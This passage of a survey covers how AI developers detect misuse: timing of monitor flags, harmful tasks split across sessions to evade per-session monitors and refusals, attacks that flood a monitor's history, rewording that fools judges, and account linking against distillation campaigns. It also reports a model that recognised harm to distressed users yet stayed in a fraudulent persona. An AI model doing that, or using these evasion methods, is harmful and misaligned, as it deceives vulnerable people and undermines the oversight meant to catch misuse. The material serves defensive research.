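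The same problem would arise in a developer's logs. An agent that sorts a company's email will read many phishing messages, so a monitor that reacts to their wording would keep flagging an innocent customer. Judging the agent's actions instead lost almost nothing on decomposition, so it looks like the better default.

### When a correct flag comes at the wrong time

AUC ignores when a monitor raises its flag. Pramod and colleagues argue that a useful flag should fall within a harm window, which they define as:

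W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful. O_exec is the first tool call after the agent commits to the user's overall goal, and is normally the call that achieves that goal.

One transcript has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. At message 14, the agent drafts an email designed to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. At message 25, it commits to sending the email. It then collects the employees' passwords and logs in to the company's staff portal. At message 67, it says it will send the company's financial data to an outside address, and at message 68 it does so. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is too early under this definition, because an unsent draft harms nobody. A flag at message 71 is correct but comes after the data has been sent.

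A monitor's first flag, t*, is the first message whose suspicion score reaches the threshold. Pramod and colleagues look for the monitor and threshold that do best on this problem:

maximise P(t* ∈ W | harmful), subject to P(any flag | harmless) ≤ 0.1

The monitor's first flag should land in the window as often as possible, while the monitor flags no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. On decomposition, the monitor that read everything and judged actions flagged 94% of harmful transcripts, but its first flag landed in the window in only 43%. The best monitor, which first extracted suspicious passages and then scored them, reached 50%. Nearly all the misses came before the window. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best threshold using the same transcripts it reported on. Choosing the threshold on separate data lowered the results by about 12 percentage points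 on average.

The timing of prompt injections was easier to detect. The window is typically only two messages long, but the same action monitor's detection fell within it in 95% of cases because the agent usually follows the planted instruction in its next message.

The Iris probe alerted late more often than early. Of 2,828 harmful test traces, its first alert came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It never alerted in the other 168. Alfano and colleagues measured timing against a single chunk, so some late alerts may have come before the real damage.

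How much a flag's timing matters depends on how the developer uses it. If a system blocks sessions automatically, an early flag interrupts a user who may have done nothing wrong, and a late one fails to prevent the harm. Staff searching last month's logs can start from a late flag and read backwards. An early flag is less useful to them because they may open the session at a harmless message and dismiss the flag.

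Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and changed the copies so that the agent refuses at the point where it would have committed to the harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies. The benchmark counts such flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. An investigator might still find them useful, since a customer who asks for a phishing campaign and is refused may well try again.

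The transcripts in the Oxford benchmark are synthetic. One language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' replies and all the simulated tool results, and another, Claude Opus 5, marked where the harm began in the decomposition cases. A third model marked 40 of the same transcripts and chose the same message as Claude Opus 5 in 27. The exact size of the timing problem is therefore uncertain, but most of the monitors tended to flag early.

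### Work with two possible purposes

Some of these disagreements about where harm begins are about purpose. When Alfano and colleagues generated tasks for their training data, they treated writing a security patch as always harmless and releasing a worm as always harmful. They counted network scanning and penetration testing as harmful only when the purpose was malicious. A monitor has to infer that purpose from the conversation, much of which the operator writes.

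In one of the test traces, a user describes a billing system that the company is retiring and tells the agent to overwrite its financial records so that nobody can recover them. The probe correctly flagged the request, which was labeled "harmful", but Kimi K3 didn't. But an administrator who really was retiring a server might type nearly the same commands.

At the same setting, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and 5.7% of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity, so security professionals would probably see far more false alarms than other programmers. On these isolated requests, Kimi K3 caught 75.5% of the harmful ones, compared with 78.7% for the probe, and flagged only 2.9% of the harmless ones. A text monitor like Kimi K3 may therefore be the better choice for short security questions, and a probe for long agent sessions.

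Anthropic had the same difficulty in biology. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules with the stated aim of finding painkillers, but the catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis. The company's biological classifier was designed to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of the work through, as intended. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and that safe access also requires evidence about the account and the institution behind it.

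### A fraud with no fraudulent messages

Sometimes the text of an exchange contains almost no evidence of harm. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a China-based studio was using Claude to run fake users on more than 20 dating apps. The studio, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, advertised the apps as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. These people had a limited allowance of messages and paid for more when they used it up.

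About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. Claude couldn't make video calls or follow customers on social media, so the studio paid these people to do both, to convince suspicious customers that the apps were genuine. Other companies' models suggested replies for these workers and generated profile pictures.

The studio's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each conversation, looked like an ordinary setup for roleplay or an AI companion. Anthropic found that no exchange showed the deception or the payments. A companion app that tells its customers they're talking to an AI could produce the same flirtatious messages without defrauding anyone. The facts that showed fraud were in the apps' advertising and payment screens, which were never part of the model's input.

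The prompt told the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. A monitor could look for those instructions, but it would also flag many harmless roleplay services that tell a model to stay in character. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which customers disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

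A classifier, a language-model judge or a probe could have scored each of those messages accurately and still missed the fraud. Its scale was easier to see outside the conversations, in the thousands of personas run through many throwaway accounts. Most of those accounts used proxy networks that Anthropic often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on message content.

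## Detecting harmful work split across sessions

The monitors described so far judge one exchange or one session at a time. An operator can evade them by decomposition, sending each harmless-looking part of a harmful task to a new session, as GTG-1002's scaffold did with its subagents. The model and the monitor start each session without context from the earlier ones, and the operator combines the results afterwards.

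Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, write a harmful goal T as the union of its parts:

T = c₁ ∪ c₂ ∪ … ∪ cₙ

When an attack is split across sessions, a per-session monitor checks only one part at a time. If no part is harmful by itself, the monitor can classify every session correctly and still miss the attack, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't solve the problem. The developer has to carry some information from one session to the next.

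### How much splitting helps an operator

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. A language model split each task into about six parts, and the team cleared the conversation between parts. Six of the agents refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, the same agents refused at least one part in only 6 to 17% of them. They fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks and 43 to 68% of the split ones.

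Three guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 parts agreed with those labels at least 94% of the time, so the guard models weren't missing obvious harm. The team also tested a small model that had been modified not to refuse. It never refused, but it didn't complete any of the whole tasks, which suggests why an operator would still split work for a stronger, monitored model.

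Isak and Dressman separated the effect of splitting a task from the effect of spreading it over sessions. They gave nine models the same parts of a task all in one prompt, one after another in a single session, or each in a new session. The two tasks were assembling a phishing kit and assembling an improvised incendiary device. They ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. The average success rate was 18.7% when the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were sent one by one in a single session, and 37.4% when each was sent in a new session.

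The rise from 26% to 37.4% is the best estimate of what an operator gains from session boundaries alone, but it is an average, and two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. Isak and Dressman also counted a run as successful if its outputs earned half the points on a checklist, so some successful runs may have produced work of little use, such as an incomplete phishing kit.

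### Three designs

The simplest design judges each session alone and gives the developer a baseline for the other two.

A second design keeps a compressed history. Software turns each of a user's messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of known attack descriptions. It keeps the closest matches (20 in Isak and Dressman's version), whichever sessions they came from. A language model then reads those messages together and gives one verdict on the user.

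Magnet, the third design, keeps an inventory of what the user has obtained. Experts first write a list of capabilities, such as a form that captures passwords, and record which ones each category of attack requires. After session j, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and returns a vector vⱼ with one digit per capability: 1 if the session produced it and 0 if it didn't. The system combines the vectors with a bitwise OR, which gives a 1 wherever any session had a 1:

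V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

For each category a, let Rₐ be the set of required capabilities. The system flags the user if, for any category,

(number of capabilities in Rₐ that V contains) / (number in Rₐ) ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

Suppose the list has six capabilities. Category A requires the first four, category B requires the last three, and θ is 75%.

| Session | Session's vector | Inventory afterwards | Category A | Category B |
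|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100000 | 100000 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 101000 | 101000 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 000100 | 101100 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

The system flags the user after the third session, although no single session produced more than two of category A's components. The repeat of the first capability in the second session had no effect. The system can list the three components, so an investigator can see why it flagged the user. The inventory takes little storage (25 bytes per user for a list of 200 capabilities), but the developer has to keep one for every user, including people it has no reason to suspect.

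### What the detector test showed

Isak and Dressman tested all three designs on 336 scenarios. The harmless ones came from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack runs. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't get a good score by flagging everyone or hardly anyone.

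| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1. All these percentages are consistent with an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If that was the split, the per-session detector caught 75 attacks, compressed history caught 121 and Magnet caught 126. The case for connecting sessions is therefore strong, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than compressed history and raised one fewer false alarm.

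These F1 scores are also a poor guide to performance on a real platform. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because precision depends on the base rate, which is far too high in a benchmark. On the same reading, Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. If its detection and false-positive rates held in the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious, Magnet would catch 75 of the malicious accounts and flag about 3,570 innocent ones, for a precision of 2% and an F1 of 4%. The real false-positive rate could be lower, since most customers' activity doesn't resemble a failed attack, but it would have to be much lower before staff could review every flag.

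### Flooding the history

An operator who guesses that the developer keeps only the most suspicious messages could try to fill the history with copies of one such message. Isak and Dressman simulated this by repeating the messages of one session in each of 100 attacks.

| Copies | Recall, compressed history | Recall, Magnet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
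| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Compressed history was as good as Magnet at 5 copies and better at 15. Its recall collapsed at 20 copies, probably because it keeps 20 messages and copies of a single message had filled every place. Removing exact duplicates before ranking would be an easy fix, although it wouldn't stop an operator who rewords each copy.

Magnet's drop in recall, from 73% to between 62% and 66%, is odd for a different reason. Copies can't remove anything from an inventory built with OR, so recall would have stayed at 73% if the extraction step were perfect. The drop must come from the language model that fills in the vectors, which presumably produces different output on different runs or misses things in longer sessions.

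When Isak and Dressman mixed more harmless sessions into the attacks, the F1 scores of all three detectors stayed fairly stable. This result doesn't support their further claim that harmless traffic obscures the signal in a compressed history.

### The case for tracking intent

Magnet ignores what users say they want. Isak and Dressman explain that intent has to be read from the prompt, which an operator can easily reword, whereas a working password form is hard to pass off as something else. Other researchers try to infer intent by reading the requests together.

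The most direct way to detect harmful work split across sessions is to reread all the requests together. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed sequential monitors, in which a language model reads all the requests so far after each new message and estimates the probability that they serve a malicious goal. In one version, the model lists up to five guesses about the user's goal, gives each a probability of harm, and reports the highest probability.

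Pramod and colleagues re-tested nine versions, whose AUC on decomposition ranged from 0.84 to 0.96. Most did about as well as the best monitors in that benchmark. The four versions that relied on worked examples gave the maximum score to 10 to 31% of harmless transcripts, so no threshold could keep their false alarms within the benchmark's 10% limit. Hiding the harmful requests among unrelated harmless ones lowered the recall of the monitors tested by no more than five percentage points. Sequential monitoring can also run on cheap models, since similar monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 with only two billion parameters.

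All of that took place within single conversations. A developer could join a user's sessions into one long record and monitor that, but the monitor would have to reread the record as it grows, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the total reading. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which introduces the CSTM-Bench benchmark, reports that accuracy also suffers.

CSTM-Bench has 26 attacks spread over many sessions, 14 ordinary harmless histories and 14 harmless histories that resemble attacks. Azarafrooz gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one session at a time, the full log of a user's messages, or a compressed history of the 50 highest-ranked messages. In a second version of the test, another model reworded the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged, making up to six attempts to get them to pass. It had to keep concrete details such as file paths and web addresses.

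| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary (of 14) | False alarms, lookalikes (of 14) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Compressed history | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model reached worse verdicts from the full log than from the compressed history, even though the log contained everything in that history. Azarafrooz concludes that the model missed the few suspicious sessions because they were surrounded by so many harmless ones, and that a larger context window wouldn't help. The longest log filled only 15% of the model's context window. In six of the reworded attacks, the model flagged a session when it read that session alone but found nothing wrong when it read the whole log.

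The per-session judge caught every original attack, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless histories. Of the reworded attacks, seven were caught only with the compressed history and one only with the full log. This result is promising, but the sample is small. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the confidence intervals overlap, the scenarios are synthetic, and every model involved came from Anthropic. Each agent in the benchmark also has a short written policy, such as a ban on customer-support agents running code, which makes violations easy to define. A developer selling general access to a model has no such policy for most of its customers.

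Azarafrooz also gives a theoretical argument for reading prompts. The operator's goal G shapes the prompts P, the prompts shape what the agent does, E, and the agent's actions leave traces in security logs, L. If each step depends only on the one before it, a result called the data processing inequality applies:

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

Here I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. Each step can lose information about the goal but not add any, so the prompts should be the best place to look. The argument fails if information about the goal can enter the record other than through the prompts, as it often can with agents. The operator's own software supplies the tool results, so a stolen customer database can appear in a session whose prompt only asks for a summary. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a monitor can extract the information, and the reworded attacks show how easily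 a language model accepts an innocent explanation.

That last result supports Isak and Dressman's objection to relying on intent. But the compressed history held up better than the other two and, unlike Magnet, doesn't need a list of known attacks. The reference version in CSTM-Bench ranks messages by how surprising they are. Isak and Dressman's version ranked them by similarity to the attack categories, so their comparison was mostly between two ways of using the same expert knowledge. Running Magnet on CSTM-Bench would be a fairer comparison, but nobody has done it yet.

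### What an inventory can miss

Like antivirus signatures, Magnet's list covers only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. The test attacks came from two categories that experts had broken down this way, so the test was close to a best case. Kothamasu and colleagues' benchmark covers a wider range of tasks and shows that splitting works in many areas of harm, but it doesn't show that a list of components would detect splitting there. Such a list may not work at all for some harms. For example, the dating-app studio obtained millions of flirtatious messages, which no expert would list as dangerous components.

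Operators can also adapt, though Isak and Dressman assume they don't. With θ at 75%, Magnet will never flag somebody who gets two of four components from another company's model. It will also never flag somebody who spreads the sessions over several accounts, because it keeps a separate inventory for each user ID. Outputs are also easier to disguise than Isak and Dressman suggest. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could make an answer unintelligible without its prompt, and Magnet doesn't read the prompt.

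A less obvious weakness is that an inventory built with OR never shrinks. Suppose each harmless session has a 0.5% chance of setting any given digit to 1, either by mistake or because the work really did involve that component. After n sessions the chance that the digit is 1 is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

which is about 92% for n = 500. If the four digits of a category are independent, a customer with 500 harmless sessions has a 96% chance of holding at least three of them and being flagged. A busy web developer could easily run that many sessions and would have plenty of honest reasons to build login forms and send emails. Letting entries expire would reduce these false alarms, at the price of missing an operator who is willing to wait.

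A penetration tester and an intruder can end up with identical inventories and differ only in permission and purpose, so intent becomes useful again. Isak and Dressman recommend keeping capability and intent as separate signals that a developer can combine. A developer could sensibly use the inventory to choose which users to examine, then have a language model read the sessions that filled it, including the prompts.

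*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that groups similar requests as they arrive, whichever account they come from, and sends a group to a second language model only when enough suspicion has built up. The system needs neither an expert list nor a single user ID, and it adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

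To test the monitor against operators who adapt, Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of it for two months, with full access to its scores and groupings. The testers found that changing vocabulary could scatter one operation among several groups, and that ambiguous examples kept in memory too long caused false alarms, as would probably happen with Magnet's inventory. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response to both findings. The testers also tried to manipulate the second model with fake approvals and classifier results, and the system caught this in 82% of 644 sessions.

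Even so, the system worked less well as the share of harmless traffic grew. With ten harmless conversations per malicious one, it caught between 81 and 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2 to 3% of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations per malicious one, it caught 66% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, while an ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate. On a large developer's platform, the ratio of harmless to malicious conversations is probably much higher.

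## Finding one operator behind many accounts

In 2025, OpenAI caught a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation. *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) reports that the developer signed up with a temporary email address, asked for one small improvement to the malware, then abandoned the account and opened another. A detector that keeps a separate history for each user ID, as Magnet does, would have had no earlier history for each new account.

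To catch an operator who uses several accounts, a developer needs account linking, the practice of inferring from shared traits that the accounts have the same operator. The developer chooses traits to compare, scores pairs of accounts on them, and joins the high-scoring pairs into clusters.

### Scoring a pair of accounts

Useful traits for linking accounts include the payment card, the range of internet addresses, the device, the sign-up pattern (such as randomly generated email names), the prompt template and the timing of requests. One shared trait is rarely strong evidence, since families share cards and colleagues share internet addresses. The standard way to combine several traits goes back to a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter on record linkage, which is the matching of files that may describe the same person.

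Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free record-matching program, defines two probabilities for each trait. Applied to accounts, m is the probability that two accounts share the trait if they have the same operator, and u is the probability that they share it if they have different operators. The match weight of a shared trait is

log₂(m/u)

and each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a common operator. If the accounts differ on the trait, the weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is usually negative. The total weight M also includes a starting value:

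M = log₂(λ/(1 − λ)) + the sum of the trait weights

Here λ is the probability that two accounts picked at random have the same operator. Given all the evidence, the probability that two particular accounts have the same operator is 2ᴹ/(1 + 2ᴹ).

Suppose one operator holds 50 of a developer's 100,000 accounts, and each of the remaining accounts has a different owner. The operator's accounts form 1,225 pairs out of about five billion, so the starting value is −22.0. The probabilities in this table are invented.

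| Trait | m | u | Weight if shared | Weight if different |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment card | 0.3 | 0.000001 | 18.2 | −0.5 |
| Address range | 0.5 | 0.001 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| Prompt template | 0.8 | 0.002 | 8.6 | −2.3 |

Adding up the weights for three different pairs of accounts gives:

| What the pair shares | Total weight | Probability of one operator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Card, address range and template | 13.8 | over 99.99% |
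| Address range and template | −4.9 | 3% |
| Card only | −7.1 | 0.7% |

The figure in the last row is low because most pairs that share a card are unrelated. About 5,000 unrelated pairs out of five billion share a card, perhaps because a parent pays for a child's account, compared with about 370 of the operator's pairs.

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds on the weight. Pairs above the upper one count as links, pairs below the lower one don't, and a person reviews the rest. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for any two chosen error rates, this rule sends the fewest possible pairs to review.

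In record linkage, m is the probability that a field matches when two records belong to the same person, and u is the probability that it matches when they belong to different people. Ordinarily, m mostly reflects data quality, because typos and changes of address make the same person's details differ. In account linking, m mostly reflects how careless the operator is, and a careful operator can lower it by buying more payment cards. A developer can estimate u from random pairs of accounts but can estimate m only from clusters it has already caught, so its estimate probably overstates how careless the remaining operators are.

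### False links

Adding the weights is valid only if the traits are independent, and in an office they aren't. Suppose half of the unrelated pairs that share an address range are colleagues who also use their company's prompt template. The chance that an unrelated pair shares both traits is then 0.0005, rather than the 0.000002 obtained by multiplying the separate chances, and the traits' combined weight falls from 17.6 to 9.6. A developer that simply added the weights would overstate the odds by a factor of 250.

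VPNs cause a different problem, since thousands of strangers may appear to share one address. A match should therefore count for less when the address is common. If a share p of all accounts use an address, two unrelated accounts both use it with probability p². Two accounts with the same operator both use it with probability of about m × p, where m is the chance that the second account uses the same address as the first. The weight of a match is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, log₂(m/p). With m at 0.5, a match on a VPN address that 2% of accounts use adds 4.6 points, while a match on an address that only five of the 100,000 accounts use adds 13.3.

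The same correction works for templates. Many people run the same public coding tools, so a shared system prompt may only show that two people downloaded the same software. Unrelated groups of attackers also use the same public frameworks, such as PentAGI.

Once the pairs have scores, the developer can draw a graph with a node for each account and a line for each link. The simplest clusters are connected components, in which every account can reach every other through some chain of links. Connected components are very sensitive to mistakes. For example, a translation agency might have 30 accounts and a university class 50. If one student works part-time at the agency and pays for a personal account with the agency's card, that single link merges the two groups into a cluster of 80 accounts, implying 1,500 connections between agency and class that nobody scored. If a student then asks about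 malware for a security course, the translators become suspects too.

Errors also add up quickly. If the scoring wrongly links one in 100,000 unrelated pairs, 100,000 accounts will have about 50,000 false links, which gives each account one on average. Above that average, even random links start to join a large share of the accounts into one cluster. A developer can reduce the damage by requiring at least two independent links between groups before merging them, or by using an algorithm that separates dense groups joined by only a few links. However, either method would also split one operator's accounts if the operator kept them in two almost completely separate sets.

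### Graph methods for money laundering

Investigators of financial crime have used graphs like this for years, and researchers can test them on bitcoin's public transaction records. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) released a dataset from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The dataset contains 203,769 transactions and 234,355 flows of money between them. Elliptic labelled 4,545 of the transactions illicit and 42,019 licit.

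Each transaction had 94 features of its own, such as its fee, and 72 that summarised its immediate neighbours. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its F1 score on illicit transactions was 0.694 with only the transaction's own features and 0.788 with both sets. A graph convolutional network, which repeatedly mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, did worse, at 0.628 (0.705 for an improved version). So information about neighbours seemed to help, but a simple summary of it worked better than a neural network designed for graphs.

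All the methods did badly after a dark market closed partway through the test period. Retraining the random forest after every time step, with the true labels for that step, didn't fix this. An AI developer will probably see a similar drop in performance when it bans a large reseller and the operators who relied on it scatter.

Later work has cast doubt on the high scores. Elliptic++, an extension of the dataset, labels bitcoin addresses rather than transactions, and a random forest had reached an F1 of about 0.85 on it. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) found that the training and test addresses came from the same periods, so the test could include patterns already present in the training data. Training the classifier on earlier addresses and testing it on later ones cut its F1 from 0.846 to 0.257. Also removing future information from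 the features raised it to 0.291, about the same as logistic regression, a much simpler method.

The original dataset has a related flaw. Liang and colleagues cite an audit by Šafář and colleagues, which found that many of the dataset's features included information from the test period, so the 2019 scores are probably too high as well. They also cite Khaleghpour and McKinney, who rebuilt the graph features using only the links visible at each point in time and found no improvement from adding them to the original features. The case for using neighbours is therefore weaker than it looked in 2019.

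Another approach scores whole groups. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) started from 49 million clusters of bitcoin addresses, each thought to have one owner, and labelled about 122,000 small groups of clusters by whether they carried money from criminals to legitimate services. The best model used data on each group and the network around it. On test data, it caught 245 of 291 suspicious groups (84%) but wrongly flagged 765 others, so only 24% of the groups it flagged were suspicious. A model that used data on each group alone did far worse.

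The team split its data randomly, so these results could have the same flaw as Elliptic++. In a separate, more convincing check, the team gave a cryptocurrency exchange 52 deposits from groups the model had flagged. The exchange's own records linked 14 of the receiving accounts (27%) to possible illicit activity, compared with less than 0.1% of its customers in general.

Bitcoin investigators face a problem similar to that of shared VPNs. They commonly assume that one person controls all the addresses that pay into a transaction, but mixing services combine payments from many people in one transaction. Weber and colleagues set these cases aside for simplicity.

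AI developers have no public equivalent of Elliptic. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, found no labelled public dataset of malicious model use and had to simulate one. Without such a dataset, outsiders can't check a developer's linking methods the way Liang and colleagues checked Elliptic++.

### The largest clusters on record

The best-documented account clusters come from distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own models, but some laboratories have copied competitors' models without permission, which takes an enormous number of requests. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek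 (over 150,000).

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and kept coordinated hours, which suggested that a program was spreading the load among them. Prompt templates can also link accounts. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for an expert data analyst, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, look suspicious even though one such request looks harmless. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used a mixture of account types.

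A laboratory can buy access to Claude from a proxy service, which resells it through accounts the service controls. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The largest campaign came later, between May and July 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used two main pools of accounts. The first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts and used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which would have made most of the traits in the worked example less useful for linking accounts. But the operators' software added the same prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and such repetition is easy to spot across millions of exchanges.

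Campaigns differ greatly in how much work each account does:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relay of its customers' requests, 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

A limit on requests per account might catch the first of these campaigns. But a Moonshot account with six exchanges a day looks like an ordinary user's, so the developer would have to link the accounts to notice the campaign.

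Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer that treated a shared proxy network as proof of a common operator would have mistaken three competing companies for one. Grouping accounts by proxy network identifies their supplier, and the developer then has to separate the supplier's customers by what they request.

### Expanding from a few known accounts

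If an operator varies the cards and addresses, the developer can still compare what the accounts ask and when they ask it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested comparing what accounts ask by planting 50 accounts, which jointly worked through a set of maths problems, among real ChatGPT conversations. Detectors that judged each account alone caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks, while detectors that looked for groups of accounts with similarly unusual topics caught it in 86 to 100% of weeks, on later data that Khilar hadn't used to design them.

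The detectors turn each account's prompts into a list of numbers describing how its topics differ from ordinary traffic. Filling half of each account with ordinary prompts shrinks that difference but barely changes its direction. A detector that compared only the directions caught the padded campaign in 57% of weeks, while two related detectors never caught it.

Innocent groups can also share a direction. Ten accounts running a standard maths test for AI models set off the same detector in every week tested, and hundreds of students can work on the same problems before a homework deadline. The planted accounts made up at least 14% of the total in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught the campaign while keeping false alarms low. In the earlier example, the operator's 50 accounts were 0.05% of the total.

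Content is more useful once the developer knows some of the operator's accounts. The method recovered 96 to 100% of the planted accounts when given 30% of them, although Khilar also supplied the size of the campaign and chose the thresholds knowing which accounts were planted.

Timing can also expand a known group, according to Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*. The method needs only the start and end times of each request. Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request through another account. The accounts take turns, so the number of requests in progress stays unusually steady. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

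R = Var(N) / (Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(Xₘ))

Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i, N is the total for the group, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. R is about 1 for unrelated accounts. If the eight workers are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random, R is about 0.2.

The developer expands a group by looking for accounts that tend to be busy when the known ones are idle, or that start a request just after a known account finishes one. One test started from 20% of the accounts in a pool that chose accounts at random. It used 20 minutes of traffic to rank the pool's remaining accounts among 742, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95. A high AUC still leaves many errors. In a similar test with an AUC of 0.97, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the pool really had, and only 72% of them belonged to it.

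The method worked perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, on a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. Khilar included the company because its traffic looks exactly like a malicious campaign's. Timing can show that accounts share software, but the developer needs other evidence to decide whether its use is malicious.

### What carries over to attacks

The timing method did no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.5) on one kind of traffic, a pool of agents that each kept one account for a whole task and paused to use tools. Many attack agents work this way, so a method that does well on distillation may be useless for finding intruders.

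Attacks are also harder to link because they are smaller. A laboratory copying a model needs a huge number of similar exchanges, while an intruder may need only a few dozen different ones. If the operator in the worked example held three accounts instead of 50, the starting value would fall from −22.0 to −30.6. Two accounts that shared the card, address range and template would then have a 97% chance of having the same operator, down from over 99.99%. The evidence would be too weak to link two accounts that shared less.

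However, the few things that attackers do repeat can be very distinctive. The developer of the ScopeCreep malware worked on it from one account after another. If those conversations included long passages of unpublished code, u for that trait would be close to zero, and a single match could outweigh the missing card and address. This is only one possible method, since OpenAI credits its large-scale process for detecting cyber abuse but doesn't explain how it connected the accounts. The victim's name, a stolen password and the address of the attacker's server are also good traits to compare.

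Even accounts that share a victim, a server address and several hundred lines of code can belong to different people. A security analyst who finds an attacker's malware on a company's network may paste the code into a model to ask what it does. To tell the analyst from the attacker, the developer would have to look at what each one asked the model to do with the code.

The developer can combine the methods. When a content monitor flags one account for malware, an investigator can search the logs for that account's code and server addresses, which may reveal the operator's other accounts. This is more practical than comparing five billion pairs of accounts, and it can work even when the operation is small.

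### New accounts and mixed traffic

Operators often continue from other accounts after a ban. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly shifted to the second pool. Replacing accounts has also become easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that tried to use a public script to register premium AI accounts, pass the CAPTCHA and text-message checks, and cancel the subscriptions immediately. Another group pooled accounts from several AI companies behind one relay program. Google suggests that developers look for these relay programs' network infrastructure, which may stay the same when the accounts change.

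An operator can also mix harmful requests with ordinary ones. This makes distillation less effective. In Khilar's test, replacing half of the maths problems with ordinary prompts reduced the copied model's improvement by 24 to 48%. But an attacker who needs one working exploit can surround the request for it with any amount of ordinary conversation and pay only for the extra requests.

A patient operator can also increase the traffic slowly, so that the developer's baseline comes to include it. When Khilar simulated this, the share of weeks in which the direction-based detector succeeded fell from 98% to 32%, and for two other detectors it fell to nearly zero. Keeping an old copy of the baseline for comparison partly defends against this.

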